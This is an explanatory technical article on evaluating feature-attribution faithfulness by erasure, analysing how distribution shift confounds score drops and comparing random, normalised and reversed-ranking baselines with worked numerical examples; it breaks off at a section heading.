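# Diagnosing whether a score drop after erasure reflects distribution shift

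## What a score drop after erasure can and cannot show

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each feature of the input (a word, a pixel, an image patch) mattered to it. If a classifier rates a film review as positive, an attribution might give "superb" a high score and "the" and "and" scores near zero. Dozens of methods produce such scores, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5.

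Evaluators want to know how faithful an explanation is, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its output. An explanation can agree with human judgement and still be unfaithful, because the model may have relied on something else. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which people find agreeable. It is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer.

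The standard test is erasure, in which the evaluator removes or overwrites the features with the highest attributions and runs the model again on the erased input. The score drop is the model's score on the original input minus its score on the erased input. A replacement scheme determines what replaces the erased features: a mask token (the placeholder that some language models use for a hidden word), a grey patch, a sampled fill, or nothing. If the model relied on the erased features, the score should fall. But the score can also fall because the damage from erasure makes the input off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs in the model's training data, and the model performs poorly on it for that reason.

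### The measures

In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "The acting is superb and the plot moves quickly" a 0.90 probability of being positive. An explainer marks "superb" as the most important word. The evaluator replaces that word with a mask token, and the probability falls to 0.40, a score drop of 0.50.

DeYoung and colleagues call this quantity comprehensiveness. For a model m, an input x, the class j that the model predicts for x, and the set r of features that the explanation selects,

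comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ.

A high value supposedly means that the explanation found the evidence the prediction needed. To measure sufficiency, the evaluator instead keeps only the selected features and erases the rest. If "superb" alone scores 0.85, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A low value is good because it means the selected word is nearly enough for the prediction. Some papers reverse the sign so that high is good. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) does this, so it helps to check the sign before comparing results across papers.

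Both measures depend on how much the evaluator erases. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, NeurIPS 2021) averages comprehensiveness over erasing 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens, and sufficiency over keeping those same percentages.

A deletion curve plots the model's score as the evaluator erases features one group after another, most important first, so the evaluator doesn't have to pick a single share to erase. Suppose the review's words are erased in four equal groups and the score goes from 0.90 to 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30. With the erased share on the horizontal axis, the area under the curve is about 0.41. A smaller area favours the explanation because it means the score fell early. An insertion curve starts from a fully erased input and restores features, most important first, so a larger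 area is better. Sarpong and Commey trace this pair of curves to work by Petsiuk and colleagues on image attribution, and point out that both depend on the replacement value.

None of these measures comes with a proof that it tracks faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question, and offered their two metrics as a starting point.

### The confound

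*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known statement of the problem. Machine learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, but an image with its most important pixels painted over does not come from the distribution of photographs. When the score falls, the evaluator can't tell whether the cause is the lost evidence or the unfamiliar input. Hooker and colleagues add that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned during training to treat it that way. Without that training, the network processes a grey patch as a colour, even though a person would read it as missing information.

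They supported this with results from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that reached 76.68% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%. But new networks of the same design, trained from scratch on equally damaged images, reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of what a network needs to classify the pictures.

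That result shows that a score can drop enormously while plenty of usable evidence remains, but not that distribution shift caused nearly all of the original network's 76-point loss. The retrained networks are different models that could learn to use whatever cues were left, and the original may have depended on fine detail that was erased.

Hooker and colleagues' small artificial example has a similar problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried any signal about the label, fitted a least-squares model, and erased features in the worst possible order, starting with those that had no signal. Accuracy still fell quickly, which they took to mean that the erasure test gave a good score to a completely wrong ranking. But every feature in that dataset also contains a share of one common noise term, much larger than the signal, and a least-squares fit will generally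 put weight on the noise-only features to subtract it. The fitted model therefore uses those features, and erasing them disrupts the subtraction. The drop is a false alarm if "important" means informative about the label, but not if it means used by this model, which is the sense relevant to faithfulness.

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (August 2026) still lists off-distribution inputs as a critical vulnerability of attribution methods that perturb inputs.

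### Splitting the drop in two

It helps to have a number for what the model would output if the features were merely unknown, with no strange object in their place. One candidate is the mean prediction over plausible fills: put natural content in the gap many times over, run the model on each version, and average. Write f(x) for the original score, f(x̃) for the score on the erased input and R for this reference. Then

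f(x) − f(x̃) = [f(x) − R] + [R − f(x̃)].

The first bracket is the information component, the part of the drop caused by losing evidence the model used, measured against the stated reference. The second is the shift component, the part caused by the model's response to the replacement itself.

For the film review, suppose a language model proposes five equally likely words for the gap in "The acting is ___ and the plot moves quickly", and the classifier scores the completed sentences at 0.92 for "great", 0.85 for "solid", 0.75 for "fine", 0.58 for "uneven" and 0.40 for "wooden". The mean is 0.70. The original sentence, with "superb", scores 0.90, so the information component is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. The masked sentence scores 0.40, as low as the one that calls the acting wooden, though it contains no criticism. The shift component is therefore 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, which means that 60% of the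 0.50 drop does not come from losing the word "superb".

The shift component can be negative. If another classifier with the same scores on natural sentences gives the masked review 0.80, the total drop is only 0.10, which splits into 0.20 of information and −0.10 of shift. An evaluator who looked at the total would conclude that the word hardly mattered. A small drop is therefore no more self-explanatory than a large one. (The information component can be negative too, when the erased word counted against the prediction.)

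The equation holds for any number R, so the meaning of the split depends entirely on the choice of reference. Sarpong and Commey set out the main options. A conditional reference draws fills that fit the features still present, as the five words above do. A marginal reference draws the missing features from their overall distribution, regardless of context. The two agree in general only when the features are independent, which words in a sentence never are. If words drawn from the marginal reference gave a mean of 0.60, the same drop of 0.50 would split into 0.30 for information and 0.20 for distribution shift, and information would now be the larger part.

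Plausible fills can also miss a feature the model uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a toy model that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two inputs are always equal, half the time both 0 and half the time both 1. Suppose we erase x₁ from the input (1, 1). The only fill that fits x₂ = 1 is x₁ = 1, so the conditional reference is 1 and the information component is zero, even though x₁ is the only feature the model uses. The marginal reference is 1/2, which gives an information component of 1/2. The nonzero value reflects the model's use of x₁, but half of the fills behind it produce the combination (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. When features are redundant, as they often are in natural text and images, the evaluator has to choose between fills that may miss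 a feature the model uses and fills that create unrealistic inputs.

### One fixed model leaves nothing ambiguous

Hase and colleagues think the confound is badly posed as Hooker stated it. When an evaluator replaces some of the input features to a single trained model and the output changes, the replacement is the only cause of the change. Asking what the output would have been if the erased input had been in-distribution means asking about a different model, one trained on different data.

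They attribute the problem to what readers expect. Readers who are told that a feature was important take this to describe how the model learned from data to treat that feature as evidence. But the model had no data to learn from on unfamiliar inputs, so its output there depends heavily on the random seed (which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples) and on the model prior, the tendencies that come from its design and training settings before it is trained on any data. An explanation or metric based on such outputs therefore reflects something other than what readers assume. They call it socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

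Their example is a BERT language model trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. The evaluator erases a word by replacing it with a mask token. Since the word was the entire input, every erased input is the same single mask token. Every score drop is therefore the word's score minus the same constant, f(mask), which is the model's score for the mask token. The dictionary has no label for the mask token, so training gives the model no target for that constant.

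The size of the drop depends on f(mask), the model's score for the mask token alone. Suppose two training runs both score "superb" 0.95 positive and "dreadful" 0.95 negative. If one run scores the mask token 0.50 positive, replacing either word with the mask produces a drop of 0.45. If the other run scores it 0.90 positive, the drop is 0.05 for "superb" and 0.85 for "dreadful", although the two runs agree on both words. BERT's original training included many mask tokens, so f(mask) is not pure chance, but that training taught the model to guess hidden words and did not determine a sentiment for a mask on its own.

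The argument is convincing about why off-distribution scores are unreliable, but it doesn't rule out the split. The objection applies to Hooker's comparison because that compares one model with another. The reference R comes from the same fixed model, run on other inputs, so the evaluator can run the model to find out how much its score would have fallen if the gap had held ordinary words. The seed problem then affects only the shift component in the example above, since the two runs agree on natural words and therefore share the same R and the same information component.

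### The case for unnatural inputs

Some researchers see no problem with off-distribution inputs. Janzing and colleagues treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, and they distinguish a true feature of an object, such as a person's actual income, from the number entered into the program. An evaluator can set the inputs to any values, even a combination that describes no real person, because the only causal relation under study is between the program's inputs and its output. On this view, the right way to drop a feature is to average the output over that feature's marginal distribution, independently of the other features, because intervening on one input leaves the others unchanged.

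Their main evidence is the toy model with two equal inputs. They use Shapley values, which average the change in output from adding each feature over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. For the input (1, 1), conditional fills give x₁ and x₂ a Shapley value of 1/4 each, even though the model doesn't use x₂, so the attribution fails to describe the function. Marginal fills give 1/2 to x₁ and zero to x₂.

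They also ran numerical tests on simulated data and smartphone sensor recordings, in which the marginal version came closer to the true contributions. Every model in those tests was linear, which made the true contributions easy to compute. But a linear function follows the same formula on the data and far away from it, so these tests could not have detected any harm from off-distribution inputs, which is a concern mainly for neural networks.

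Hsia and colleagues supply a much harder test. They wrapped a BERT classifier in a second program that detects whether an input is an original text, a text with the explanation's words removed, or those words alone. Originals pass through to the classifier untouched. When the detector finds that the explanation's words are missing, the wrapper sets the confidence in the predicted label to zero. Predictions on original texts stay the same and so do the explanations, each of which consists of the top 10% of tokens. Comprehensiveness does this:

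| Explanation | Movies, plain model | Movies, wrapped | BoolQ, plain model | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random tokens | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Movies is a set of film reviews, BoolQ a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, and Integrated Gradients and LIME are two popular attribution methods. (The published figures for random tokens are identical on both datasets, which may be a copying slip.)

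A strict interventionist can accept all of this, because the wrapped model is a different function and removing those tokens from its input does destroy its confidence. But someone who asks why the system rated a review as positive wants to know how it handles reviews, and the wrapper doesn't change that. The reference R would hardly change either, provided the detector classifies naturally filled texts as originals, so nearly all of the gain from 0.01 to 0.65 would be in the shift component. The wrapper is a deliberate trick, so we can't infer much from it about how large the shift component is in ordinary models. It does prove that comprehensiveness can take almost any value without changing anything an ordinary user would see.

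Two of Janzing's co-authors later moved some way towards this position. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) consider a model that matches the truth wherever data exists and behaves arbitrarily elsewhere. The model has zero test error, but its marginal Shapley values can still be badly misleading. They propose keeping the intervention but discarding any resulting input that falls outside the region where data lies. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* likewise warns that off-distribution evaluation can hide a model's dependence on sensitive attributes.

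In the toy model, this restriction gives the unread input undeserved credit again. If we set x₂ to 1 and allow only combinations that occur in the data, only (1, 1) remains, and the output is 1. When two features always vary together in the data, no method confined to that data can identify which one the model reads.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between the interventional and conditional references depends on the question. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change this particular bank's model, so the interventional reference is right. In the paper's test on peer-to-peer loans, changing the features that this reference ranked highest cut the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those the conditional reference ranked highest. This result was nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model the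 test and the interventional ranking use nearly the same formula. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to learn about the genes, not about a particular model, so the conditional reference fits better. On real gene-expression data with a simulated response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes, it recovered more of those 40 than the interventional reference did.

How an evaluator should interpret a score drop depends on the question. If the question is how the model responds when these words are masked, the whole drop is the answer and no diagnosis is necessary. This matters for a system that will receive masked or truncated inputs in use. If the question is why the model gave the original, natural input its score, the part of the drop caused by distribution shift contaminates the measurement. Most people who report comprehensiveness are asking the second question.

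### Three claims that people rest on a drop

Evaluators use score drops to support claims of quite different strength, and the shift component does different damage to each.

One claim is that a feature mattered for a single input, for example that the model rated this review as positive partly because of "superb". This claim requires an information component clearly above zero. A total drop of 0.50 doesn't show this, because distribution shift alone could account for all of it. The evaluator also has to name the reference, or the claim has no definite meaning.

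An evaluator may also want to show that an explanation beats chance. To do this, they compare the drop with the random-removal baseline, which is the drop from erasing the same amount of input at random. Distribution shift matters less if it affects both erasures equally, because it then cancels in the subtraction. In the single-word classifier, f(mask) shifts every drop by the same constant for words with the same predicted class, so their order doesn't change. But the drops for positive and negative words moved in opposite directions, so the shift doesn't cancel between classes. In longer texts, each erasure leaves a different input, so the evaluator has to check whether the shift is equal.

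People most often want to show that explainer A is better than explainer B. If each drop is the sum of an information component I and a shift component S, the difference between the two drops is (I_A − I_B) + (S_A − S_B). Suppose erasure with A produces a drop of 0.50, with 0.20 from information and 0.30 from shift, while erasure with B produces a drop of 0.40, with 0.30 from information and 0.10 from shift. A scores better on the reported metric, even though B found more of the evidence the model used. A fair comparison requires the same replacement scheme for both explainers, but this doesn't guarantee equal shift, because one explainer may select a whole phrase while the other selects scattered single words.

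Wrapping the model can change how explainers rank even when their explanations stay the same. On Movies, LIME scores highest on the plain model, followed by Integrated Gradients and then attention. Wrapping reverses this order, though the top scores are close together and each explainer had its own wrapper. On BoolQ, wrapping moves random tokens above attention, if the published random figures are right for that dataset.

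### When a check is informative

A check on a score drop is a further measurement meant to help decide whether the drop comes mostly from lost information or mostly from distribution shift. It helps only if its result is more probable under one of these hypotheses than under the other. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of those two probabilities.

Suppose a large drop occurs in 80% of cases where information loss dominates and in 75% of cases where distribution shift dominates. The likelihood ratio is about 1.07, so an evaluator who started at even odds would end with only a 52% probability that information loss dominates. Now suppose some other result occurs in 60% of information-loss cases and 15% of shift cases. The ratio is 4, so observing that result would raise the probability from 50% to 80%. Not observing it would lower the probability from 50% to 32%, because the result is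 absent in 40% of information-loss cases and 85% of shift cases.

The most common mistake is to assume that an unfamiliar input means a large shift component. The shift component depends on how the model responds to the input, not on how odd the input looks. A model can respond to a bizarre input just as it would to an average fill, in which case the shift component is zero. The shift component can also be large for a replacement that no human reader would notice. Almost every review containing a mask token looks unnatural, whatever caused the score drop, so confirming that one looks odd is only weak evidence of a large shift component.

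The probabilities in the ratio should ideally be estimated from models whose reliance on particular features is known in advance, but for most checks in common use nobody has estimated them. Ratios from several checks can be multiplied only when the checks are independent given the cause. Two checks that use the same language model to judge what is natural will tend to go wrong on the same inputs, so the second adds much less evidence than its own ratio suggests.

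## Comparing the drop with random removal

The easiest way to check a score drop is to erase random features and see whether the score falls as far. If masking almost any word of a review lowers the score by 0.45, a drop of 0.50 from masking "superb" is weak evidence that the model relied on "superb".

The evaluator counts the features that the explanation selected, erases the same number at random from the same input with the same replacement scheme, and records the drop. One draw may hit an important word, so the evaluator repeats this many times and uses the mean drop as the random-removal baseline. If single draws have a standard deviation of 0.08, the mean of 50 draws has a standard error of about 0.011. The evaluator then subtracts the baseline from the drop caused by erasing the selected features. Reporting the spread of the draws is also useful, because an excess of 0.10 is far larger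 than the random variation if draws vary by 0.02, but within it if they vary by 0.15. A useful summary is the share of draws whose drop is at least as large as the explanation's.

Some evaluators divide by the random baseline instead of subtracting it. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) does this for each faithfulness score, so values above one mean better than random. Division doesn't cancel the distribution shift that both removals share. Suppose lost information lowers the score by 0.20 under the explanation's removal and by 0.02 under random removal, and distribution shift adds 0.30 to each drop. Subtracting the drops gives 0.18, the correct difference in information loss. Dividing them gives 0.50/0.32, or about 1.6, although the explanation's removal lost ten times as much information.

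### What the subtraction leaves

The split for comparing two explainers applies here too, with D for the drop and averages over the draws for random removal:

D(explanation) − D(random) = [I(explanation) − I(random)] + [S(explanation) − S(random)].

The evaluator wants to measure the difference in information lost between the two removals. The effect of distribution shift cancels out only if it changes the model's score by the same amount in both.

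In the nine-word review, masking "superb" lowered the score by 0.50, with 0.20 due to lost information and 0.30 to shift. Suppose masking one of the other eight words lowers the score by 0.33 on average, with 0.03 due to lost information and 0.30 to shift. The excess over this baseline is 0.17, which equals the extra information lost with "superb". Now suppose the classifier barely reacts to masks in place of words like "the" and "and", so that the average shift for the other words is only 0.10. The baseline falls to 0.13 and the excess rises to 0.37. More than half of that excess is due to shift, and the information lost with "superb" is still 0.20.

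Subtracting the random-token score can fail badly, as Hsia and colleagues' wrapped classifier shows. On Movies, LIME's excess over random falls from 0.37 on the plain model to 0.17 on the wrapped one, while attention's rises from 0.17 to 0.24. The explanations are the same for both models, so subtraction hasn't removed the wrapper's effect.

Even when the shift cancels, the excess over the random-removal drop is a relative measure, because random removal also removes evidence. If a model relies equally on every word, no explanation, however faithful, can cause a larger drop than random removal.

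### Matching the random draws to the explanation

Explanations rarely look like random selections. On a photograph, an attribution tends to pick out an object, so erasing it leaves one grey silhouette, whereas random removal leaves grey speckle throughout. In text, explainers tend to select content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives), and some select whole phrases, whereas random removal takes scattered words, many of them function words. This mismatch can bias the comparison in either direction. For example, speckle may disturb an image classifier far more than a silhouette does, in which case the baseline drop from random removal is too high and a good explanation fails the check.

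The remedy is to restrict the random draws so that they resemble the explanation's selection.

| Match on | How to draw | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Count | The same number of features | Which features, and where they are |
| Contiguity | Runs of the same lengths at random places; for an image, the explanation's own mask, shifted | What the runs contain, and whether they cut across phrases |
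| Position | Features from the same sentence or the same part of the image | Word class, spacing |
| Word class | A noun for a noun, an adjective for an adjective | How rare the word is, how well its neighbours predict it |
| Frequency | Words about as common in ordinary text | Grammatical role, position |

Frequency matters partly because language models often split a rare word into several tokens, so masking it leaves a longer run of masks. An evaluator could also match on a discriminator's output, which would control for detectability directly.

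A random baseline can match the number of tokens an explanation removes on average but not in each text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) draws random tokens to match the average number perturbed across the dataset. If an explanation masks two tokens in one text and ten in another, a baseline that masks six in each matches neither. These errors may not average out, because the effect of masking on a model's output may not be proportional to the number of tokens masked.

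In this invented example, the result depends on whether the randomly removed words are adjacent. An explainer marks four adjacent words in a 24-word review, and masking them lowers the model's score by 0.36. The evaluator makes 200 random draws of four words each. The mean drop is 0.12, and only three draws reach 0.36, so the explanation passes comfortably. The evaluator then tries the other 20 runs of four adjacent words in the review. Their mean drop is 0.35, and nine of them reach 0.36 or more, so the explanation now ranks near the middle.

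Suppose the information component, measured with natural fills, is 0.06 for all three removals. The shift component is then 0.30 for the explanation, 0.06 for scattered words and 0.29 for adjacent runs. This classifier's score drops more when the four masks are adjacent, and the explainer happened to select four adjacent words, so the count-matched excess of 0.24 was entirely due to shift.

Stricter matching can hide evidence for a correct explanation. If the explanation selects "superb" and the evaluator compares it only with other rare, emotive adjectives in the same review, the model probably uses the randomly drawn words too, so the excess will be small. Each added condition also leaves fewer possible draws. It is sensible to report the count-matched result next to one or two stricter ones, and to treat an excess that disappears under contiguity matching as unproven.

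Random explanations have also been used to test the metrics themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) scored six metrics on "diagnosticity", or how often a metric rates relatively faithful explanations above random ones. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scored highest, and the paper recommends them. But the algebra above applies here too, and a metric can rate an explainer's output above random tokens because removing the explainer's selections causes a larger shift.

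### Floors

As the erased share grows, random removal and the explanation's removal leave increasingly similar inputs. With everything erased, the inputs are identical and the excess drop is zero. The check becomes uninformative before that point, once random removal has lowered the score as far as it can go. In the test by Hooker and colleagues, randomly removing 90% of the pixels reduced accuracy to 0.5%, so no explanation could have produced a drop more than half a percentage point larger.

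A classifier can still give a high score to an input after most of it has been erased. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) masks words in a fragment of a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", in order of importance. The classifier initially scores the fragment 99.1% positive. The score falls to 71.7% with "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" masked, but rises to 94.8% with two more words masked. This model apparently treats a nearly empty review as positive, so positive reviews have little room to fall under heavy masking, while negative reviews probably have a lot. An evaluator should check the score of the fully erased input before choosing how much to erase, and should report the two classes separately.

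### Why baselines differ between models

Researchers also use erasure scores to compare models, assuming that a higher average score means a more interpretable model. Crothers and colleagues tested this assumption with BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of similar design, on four text-classification datasets. They masked tokens in order of importance until the predicted class changed. The score is one minus the average share of tokens masked, and an input whose class never changes counts as fully masked.

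On Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless, the two classifiers were about equally accurate (macro F1 of 90.3 for BERT and 90.7 for RoBERTa), but BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8. The predicted class never changed for 9% of comments with BERT and 86% with RoBERTa.

About 91% of the comments in the validation set are harmless. If the tested sample had the same balance, then given those percentages, roughly 80% of it must have been harmless comments that BERT switched to calling toxic as masks replaced their words. Crothers and colleagues point out that deleting words from a harmless comment almost never makes it toxic, so the switch looks like a reaction to the masks. RoBERTa seems to treat a string of masks as harmless. Most of the difference in score probably comes from how each model classifies masked text and has little to do with how well anyone can explain the models.

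Subtracting each model's own random baseline wouldn't make the models comparable. When masking every token in a comment doesn't change RoBERTa's prediction, masking tokens in random order usually won't either, so the comment adds almost nothing to the excess over random. Crothers and colleagues advise against comparing models this way, though they accept masking scores for comparing explanations of one model. They also cite an earlier finding that untrained networks score well above random masking. An untrained network has learned no evidence, but its output still depends more on some inputs than on others, and an explainer can find those inputs. An excess over random removal therefore shows that the model is sensitive to the removed inputs, but that sensitivity may not come from anything it learned.

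Models can also differ in the range of scores that any explanation could reach. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, study the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which is the score drop averaged over every step of the deletion curve. They searched all possible orders of erasure on short restaurant and business reviews and found that the highest attainable AOPC was about 0.8 for one BERT model and about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model. A score of 0.25 is therefore near the maximum for one and poor for the other. Their correction is

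normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where the limits are the lowest and highest AOPC that any order gives for that model and input.

We can compare this correction with a random baseline using four toy models from the paper. Each model has four binary inputs and outputs 1 when all of them are set to 1, as they are here. Two are weighted sums, f₁ with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and f₂ with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The other two combine pairs of inputs with weights 0.7 and 0.3. In f₃ a pair counts if either input is present, and in f₄ only if both are. The limits below are from the paper, and the random averages were calculated over all removal orders.

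| Model | Lowest AOPC | Random order, average | Highest AOPC | Random order, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (spread-out weights) | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| f₂ (one dominant weight) | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| f₃ (either input is enough) | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| f₄ (both inputs necessary) | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.67 |

A perfect explanation beats random removal by 0.125 on f₁ and by 0.275 on f₂. The margin is larger on f₂ because f₂ concentrates its reliance on one input. Both explanations are perfect, so normalisation correctly gives each a score of 1. But a normalised score alone doesn't show whether an explanation beats random removal. A score of 0.5 is better than random on f₃ and worse on f₄. Reports of normalised scores should therefore include the random baseline on the same scale.

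For longer texts, Edin and colleagues estimate the limits with a beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. This took about a minute for a 100-token input on one data-centre GPU and about ten minutes for 512 tokens, although news articles required a search 200 times as wide. Normalising changed the ranking of models considerably on some datasets. For comprehensiveness, the rank correlation between raw and normalised scores was 0.25 on the news articles and 0.93 on film reviews. The ranking of explainers changed much less, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. On a single input it can't change, because normalising applies the same linear formula to every explainer's score.

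None of this removes distribution shift. The search for the highest AOPC selects the masking order that causes the largest drop, even if the drop comes from the model responding unusually to the masks themselves. The limits therefore include the effect of distribution shift, as the scores do.

### Replacing random draws with the reversed explanation

Averaging many random draws takes a lot of computation. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) proposes a comparison that takes less. It reverses the explanation's ranking, scores the reversed version with the same metric, and subtracts that score from the original score. A large positive gap should mean that the explanation is much better than a typical ordering.

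They tested how well this gap preserves the order of the original scores. On two small tabular datasets, with nine and ten features, they could check every possible ranking, more than 3.6 million for the larger. The gap had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the original score on one dataset and 0.74 on the other, and random baselines needed more than six draws per explanation to match that. The advantage over a single random draw also held for models whose training included masked inputs.

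The comparison puts random baselines at an unnecessary disadvantage. They change the original order of the explanations only because each explanation gets new random draws. If an evaluator uses the same draws for every explanation of an input, they subtract the same number from each, so the order can't change, even with one draw.

Using the reversed ranking as the baseline, by contrast, can change which ranking scores higher. In f₄ from the table above, erasing one input from each pair first gives the highest possible AOPC, 0.925, and the reverse of that order gives 0.825, a gap of 0.10. Erasing the heavier pair and then the lighter one gives 0.85 and its reverse gives 0.65, so the order with the lower AOPC has the larger gap, 0.20.

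The reversed ranking may be a worse control than random removal for diagnosing shift. If an explanation ranks content words first, its reverse ranks function words first, so the two erased inputs would differ in kind more than the explanation's input would differ from a randomly erased one. Eiras-Franco and colleagues set out to measure how an explanation ranks among its alternatives, and their tests don't address whether shift contributes to the gap.

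### Whether generic damage cancels

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) claim that taking the difference between two orderings does remove the effect of shift. They erase parts of the model instead of parts of the input. An attribution method ranks the rows of a language model's weight matrices, where each row produces one internal value. They set a share of the rows to zero, once for the lowest-ranked rows and once for the highest-ranked, and take the difference between the two perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, so lower is better. The two smallest models in the audit score 16.5 and 13.3 when intact. Both runs zero the same number of rows in the same model, so any damage that doesn't depend on which rows are zeroed should be equal in both and cancel.

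A shock that adds the same amount to the loss in both arms cancels when the losses are subtracted, but not when the perplexities are. Suppose the losses would be 3 and 4 without the shock, for perplexities of about 20 and 55 and a gap of about 35. A shock that adds 5 to both losses leaves their difference at 1, but it raises the perplexities to 2,981 and 8,103 and the gap between them to 5,122, about 150 times what it was.

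Subtracting perplexities also makes the random control very noisy. For a random ranking, the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked rows are both random sets, so the expected gap is zero. On Gemma-3-12B the measured gap was about −3 billion, more than a thousand times the size of the gap for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the attribution methods under test. Eswar and colleagues treat near-zero or negative random gaps as evidence that zeroing rows doesn't create the asymmetry by itself, but a gap this large mainly shows that raw perplexity is an unsuitable scale. Taking logarithms helps their case, because the two sets then differ by 8.4 for LRP and by 3.1 for the random ranking.

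Zeroing the rows that LRP ranks lowest and zeroing those it ranks highest do not shock the model equally, so comparing the two arms does not cancel the shock. On LLaMA-3.1-8B with 30% of rows zeroed, perplexity is 830 in the low-ranked arm, 8.3 million in the high-ranked arm, and 762,286 under random removal. In natural logarithms, the low-ranked arm is 6.8 below random removal and the high-ranked arm is only 2.4 above it. Most of the gap between the arms therefore exists because zeroing the low-ranked rows, which the model can spare, avoids the collapse that random removal causes.

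The audit also contains a real counterpart to the four-word example. Its controls zero as many rows in each layer as a given method does, but choose the rows within each layer at random. LRP's choice of dispensable rows beats unrestricted random removal by a factor of about 900, but its layer-matched control reaches a perplexity of 459, which is better than LRP's own 830. On this model, LRP's success at finding dispensable rows comes from choosing the right layers, and its choices within layers do slightly worse than chance. Integrated Gradients does beat its layer-matched control, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301.

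The paper's later experiments, in which the evaluators zero rows chosen to make a model refuse harmful requests, are more convincing. For prompts about hate, the model refused 81% of the time with LRP's rows zeroed and 27% with layer-matched random rows. For medical prompts, the figures were 77% and 0.3%. General damage tends to produce gibberish and seldom produces a specific, appropriate refusal, and the models edited for hate and crime kept nearly their original perplexity. The case against general damage is weaker for the medical and legal edits, because they zeroed about 10% of the rows and the models' scores on school mathematics fell to zero.

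### Measuring displacement as well as count

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) directly checks part of the equal-strangeness assumption on surveillance video. The paper describes each video with a graph of agents, actions and outcomes. It removes nodes from the graph, uses a generative model to rebuild the video's features from what remains, and runs existing anomaly detectors on the result. It then reports the loss in AUC, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well a detector's scores separate anomalous frames from normal ones.

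Removing every chain of nodes that leads to an outcome lowered the six detectors' scores by between 4.2 and 6.8 points. Removing the same number of random nodes had effects ranging from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 1.1. Removing the chains lowered scores more than random removal did for all six detectors, and the confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. However, every estimate lies towards the low end of a wide interval, so the size of the difference is much less certain than its sign.

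They then measured how far each deletion moved the rebuilt features. Across all videos, the typical random deletion moved them farther than the targeted one did (median cosine similarity to the unmasked version of 0.955 against 0.977). On the anomalous videos, the typical random deletion moved them slightly less (0.989 against 0.983). So the size of the change can't easily explain why only the targeted deletion hurt the detectors, which makes this better evidence than a count match alone.

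The direction of the change could still matter. Targeted deletion removes whole connected chains, while random deletion is scattered. Targeted deletion also takes every outcome chain in the video, so no other chains remain to serve as a shape-matched control. The result also depends on how the graph model was trained. Its training objective pushed the representation of a graph without its outcome chains away from that of the full graph, and used labels for which videos were anomalous. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev trained the model without that objective, targeted and random deletion had the same small effect on all six detectors. When they added a similar objective to the generative model, random deletion became very damaging, and it lowered one detector's score by 43 points more than targeted deletion did. The detectors were the same in all three versions, so the excess of the targeted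 drop over a count-matched random drop can appear, vanish or change sign purely because of how the evaluator produces the erased input.

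## Comparing deletion with insertion

Deletion and insertion curves test the same feature ranking, but deletion starts from the natural input and insertion from the fully erased one. Distribution shift should therefore grow as deletion removes features and shrink as insertion restores them. A score drop early in deletion is less likely to come from this shift, because most of the input is still natural. An explanation that does well on both curves has support from both lightly and heavily erased inputs.

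This reasoning depends on shift growing steadily with the share of the input erased, which is not guaranteed. A single mask token lowered the film-review classifier's score by 0.30 through shift alone.

### Running both curves

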